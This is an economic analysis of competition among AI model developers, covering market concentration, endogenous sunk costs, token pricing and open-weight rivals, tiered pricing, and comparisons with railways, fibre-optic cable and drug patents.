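*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* made the case for natural monopoly in 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised that argument in *Concentrating Intelligence*, after 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4. They argued that the cost of a frontier model rises quickly, so a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster.

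So far, at least at OpenAI, gross profit has grown faster than R&D spending, rising about fivefold between 2024 and 2025 while R&D spending rose about 2.5-fold.

Korinek and Vipra also compare AI with digital platforms such as social networks, where fierce early competition left only one or two companies. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, but ChatGPT is hardly more useful to one person because others use it. This weakens the case for a single winner. User data helps to improve a model, though it isn't the main source of gains, and some customers stay out of habit. The strongest force towards monopoly that they describe is an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner. Anthropic seems to take this loop seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that the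 company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves one.

Market shares suggest that the market supports a few large firms rather than one. Du measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, roughly the change from a market of two equal firms to one of five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", but the 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and the four largest firms still had 81% of the market.

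The revenue leader has also changed. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was higher than OpenAI's. A developer can therefore still overtake the leader, but only with a very large budget.

### Spending that grows with the market

If development costs stayed the same while sales grew, they would eventually become a small share of total costs. Xing expects this for successful models. The economist John Sutton gave a reason to doubt it in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Technology determines some fixed costs, such as the cost of one efficient factory. But companies choose how much to spend on research and advertising, and they spend more when the market is larger, because a better product then wins more sales. Sutton called such spending endogenous sunk costs.

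A simplified version of Sutton's model shows the difference. Customers spend S a year in total, and n equal firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each firm earns S/n² after its direct costs, and new firms enter until that only just covers the fixed cost F. If F can't change, the number of firms is:

n = √(S/F)

So a market 100 times as large has ten times as many firms. Now suppose that firms choose F, and that making a product 1% better raises the fixed cost by γ%. The number of firms then satisfies:

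n + 1/n – 2 = γ/2

Market size no longer appears. If γ is 4.5, there are four firms however large the market becomes, and each spends S/16 on development.

| Yearly sales in the market | Firms if F is always $1 billion | F as a share of sales | Firms if they choose F | Development spending per firm | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 | 32% | 4 | $0.6 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | 10 | 10% | 4 | $6 billion | 25% |
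| $1 trillion | 32 | 3% | 4 | $63 billion | 25% |

The value of γ is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for AI. But the general pattern fits the industry well. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised development spending every year as sales grew, and the number of companies at the frontier has stayed small.

Development spending has also fallen as a share of sales, which looks more like the left side of the table. OpenAI's R&D fell from 211% of revenue in 2024 to 147% in 2025, and Anthropic's fell from very roughly 130% in 2025 to about 60% in the first half of 2026. But both companies started far above any level they could sustain, so the share had to fall under either theory. Sutton's argument would be wrong only if the share kept falling towards zero, and it is still far above that.

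Prices also rise less than proportionally with development spending. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher token price. At that rate, a model that costs ten times as much to train would sell for about 2.7 times as much per token, so the developer would have to sell about 3.7 times as many tokens for revenue to rise tenfold too. The sample is small and the estimate is borderline significant.

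### Tokens as a commodity

A commodity is a product that buyers treat as the same no matter who sells it. Xing argues that tokens are becoming commodities because customers care about the quality and speed of an answer, not whose chips produced it. thomaaaskirk expects the price to approach the cost of inference if progress slows and customers can switch easily. Selling AI would then resemble selling electricity or petrol, with profits of about 3% of sales, compared with operating margins of 20–30% for a typical online software company.

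In 2024 this already seemed to be happening. Korinek and Vipra wrote that competition was close to Bertrand's description, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. The top four developers' models were nearly interchangeable. In blind comparisons, users preferred the best model's answer to the fourth-best model's only 58% of the time.

Gross margins at both OpenAI and Anthropic have risen since then. According to Tully, the number of businesses paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. Xing also notes that companies' prices for similar ability can differ more than tenfold, which wouldn't last in a true commodity market.

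Companies that host the same open-weight model compete much more like sellers of a commodity. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and lets anyone download its weights. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) gives Amazon's price as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Two days later, ModelIndex.ai's *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine providers. The cheapest charged $0.90 and $2.70, and several others charged the same as Amazon.

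Hosts may charge similar prices and still sell above cost. Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek's R1. Scaling up DeepSeek's cost of $0.30 per million output tokens in proportion, and using the higher chip rents of September 2026, gives a cost of about $0.73 for Ergo, roughly a quarter of its cheapest price. The estimate is crude, since hosts have idle chips and different hardware, but it suggests that in the first days hosts were following Amazon's price list more than cutting prices toward their costs.

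Amazon doesn't need to recover Ergo's development cost from token prices. As Fried points out, it can give the model away and still earn money by running it in its own data centres. Rolfes argues that Meta can price its Muse Spark model near or below cost because it earns its money from advertising. In an interview for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge*, Rolfes made the same point about Nvidia, which can offer cheap open models because they help it sell chips. These companies can do well while charging less than OpenAI or Anthropic would need to cover development.

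How far this limits the leading developers depends on how good the cheap models are. Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo, and they vary a great deal by test:

| Test | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| Amazon's own unpublished coding tasks | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 9.0 |

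Ergo beats the leading closed models on a public coding test and trails them on the other two. Amazon kept its own tasks out of Ergo's training, so they are probably a better guide to new work, although Amazon also chose them. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on these tasks. Ergo beats Opus 4.8 on all three tests. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8 in July, so for some work a customer could buy the same ability five months later for about an eighth of the price.

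### Quality, price tiers and scarce capacity

A leading developer can still charge more than Ergo if its extra quality is worth paying for. Rolfes' formula for the cost of a completed task gives a way to estimate how much more:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of a failure × (1 – p))/p

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A failure costs money because someone has to notice it and clean up. Rolfes assumes 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens per attempt and $17 per failure, about ten minutes of an employee's time. At list prices, an attempt costs about 10 cents with Ergo and about 48 cents with Opus 5.5, if Anthropic charges a fifth as much for input as for output, as it does on other models.

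At the success rates from Amazon's own tasks, customers should be willing to pay up to about $5.30 for an Opus 5.5 attempt before Ergo becomes the better deal, but no more than 13 cents if failures cost nothing. The two models cost the same per completed task when a failure costs about $1.17. Opus 5.5 is therefore cheaper for work that a person has to check, and Ergo is cheaper for work the customer can simply retry. These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

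The advantage disappears quickly as cheap models improve. Rolfes calculates that Muse Spark, at $4.25 per million output tokens, would match Opus 4.8's cost per task if it succeeded 87.6% of the time, assuming Opus succeeds 90% of the time.

Customers differ in how much quality and speed they need, so a developer can earn more by selling several versions than by charging one price. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the best set of versions and prices for a single seller that can't see how much each customer values the product. In the simplest case there are two kinds of customer, and the seller gives the high-value kind the full service. It treats the low-value kind as if they valued quality at:

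w(low) – (f(high)/f(low)) × (w(high) – w(low))

The w terms are what each kind of customer would pay for a unit of quality, and the f terms are their shares of all customers. Suppose a fifth of customers value a unit at $20 and the rest at $8. The formula gives 8 – ¼ × 12 = $5, so the seller offers the second group a weaker version than they would pay for, because a better cheap version would tempt the first group to switch to it. In this model, the seller can charge each group a fixed fee plus a price per token, with higher markups for heavier users.

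That result assumes a monopoly. Anthropic does the opposite for some large customers, giving them discounts for signing long contracts, probably because rivals are competing for them. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025), a later version of the paper, adds open-source competitors and finds that they change how much computing customers buy and which customers the leader serves.

Speed is another way to separate customers. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, modelled a seller offering a fast and a slow service, using performance data from real Nvidia chips. Customers in a hurry chose the fast one without being asked how much they cared about time. The seller made 26–66% more profit than with the best single service, mainly when hardware costs were a large share of a request's value. Amazon is trying something similar with Ergo. Its standard service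 writes more than 400 tokens a second, and a version on new Amazon chips can reach 2,200. Other hosts can't copy these chips, even though they can copy Ergo's weights.

Prices in 2026 do show separate tiers. Rolfes calculated gross margins for several models in July, assuming that each costs $7 per million output tokens to serve:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Implied gross margin |
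|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | $4.25 | –65% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $6 | –17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | $50 | 86% |

The margins at the top are plausible, but those at the bottom are probably wrong, because small models cost less to serve. After OpenAI's 80% cut two weeks later, Luna's output price was about $1.20 per million tokens. If Luna cost $7 per million to serve, OpenAI would lose about $5.80 on each million at that price.

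Rolfes argued that the price war was confined to the cheap tier, and that a cut of 15% or more in Anthropic's or OpenAI's flagship price by the end of August would prove this wrong. The Fable line had no such cut by then, but Fable 5.2 came out in November 20% cheaper than its predecessor. Premium models still cost far more than cheap ones, but competition can lower their prices too.

Switching costs may help Anthropic keep its customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54% of business spending on AI coding and argues that customers have built it too deeply into their systems to change models easily. But Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Mowshowitz blames this partly on a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If that is right, customers'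 loyalty depends heavily on quality, though seasonal changes may also have slowed growth.

Scarce chips also support prices. In the example of A and B, each company could serve the whole market. If each instead has only enough chips for half of it, B gains little by undercutting A, because it can't serve A's customers. The price then stays at the level where demand matches the available chips.

But a developer benefits from a shortage only if it secured its chips at the old price. Anthropic's margin shrank when it had to buy short-term compute. Much of the extra money from a shortage goes to chip owners, which often aren't the companies that paid to develop the models.

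### Railways, fibre and drugs

Private investors paid for most of the railways in Britain and the United States, and many of these investors lost money. In the 1870s and 1880s, US companies with parallel lines between Chicago and the East Coast fought rate wars that pushed prices towards the cost of running the trains. Customers in towns with only one line paid much more. After a financial panic in 1893, companies that ran about a quarter of US track were insolvent and under court control. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan then merged competing lines, and the new owners could charge enough to make a profit.

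The rate wars resemble the example of A and B because the track was a sunk cost and rivals offered the same journey. But track lasts for decades, so even someone who bought it out of bankruptcy had time to earn money from it. A railway could also be the only one in town, whereas customers can use any AI model from anywhere.

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, expecting internet traffic to grow faster than it did. Better equipment also let each fibre carry far more data, so prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. The new owners could make money at prices that had ruined the previous owners, and internet users got cheap capacity for years.

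Fibre is a better comparison for data centres than for models. Unused cable was still useful when traffic caught up, but a model left unused for three years would be far behind its rivals. AI chips fall in between, since they keep working but lose value as newer ones arrive. Chips were in short supply in 2026, while most of the new fibre was idle in 2002. If demand for AI fell short, the losses would fall on those who had promised to pay for the capacity, including Anthropic, which can't cancel most of its contracts.

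Drug companies face the closest version of the developers' problem. They pay for years of research and for the many candidates that fail, and then make each pill for very little. They recover the money because patents keep copies off the market. When patents expire, prices fall towards manufacturing cost. In a 2019 analysis, the US Food and Drug Administration found that the price drops by more than 95% once six or more companies sell generic versions.

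Developers protect their models mainly by keeping the weights secret, which doesn't stop a rival from building an equally good model. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months, whereas a successful drug usually has more than ten years of sales before generics arrive.
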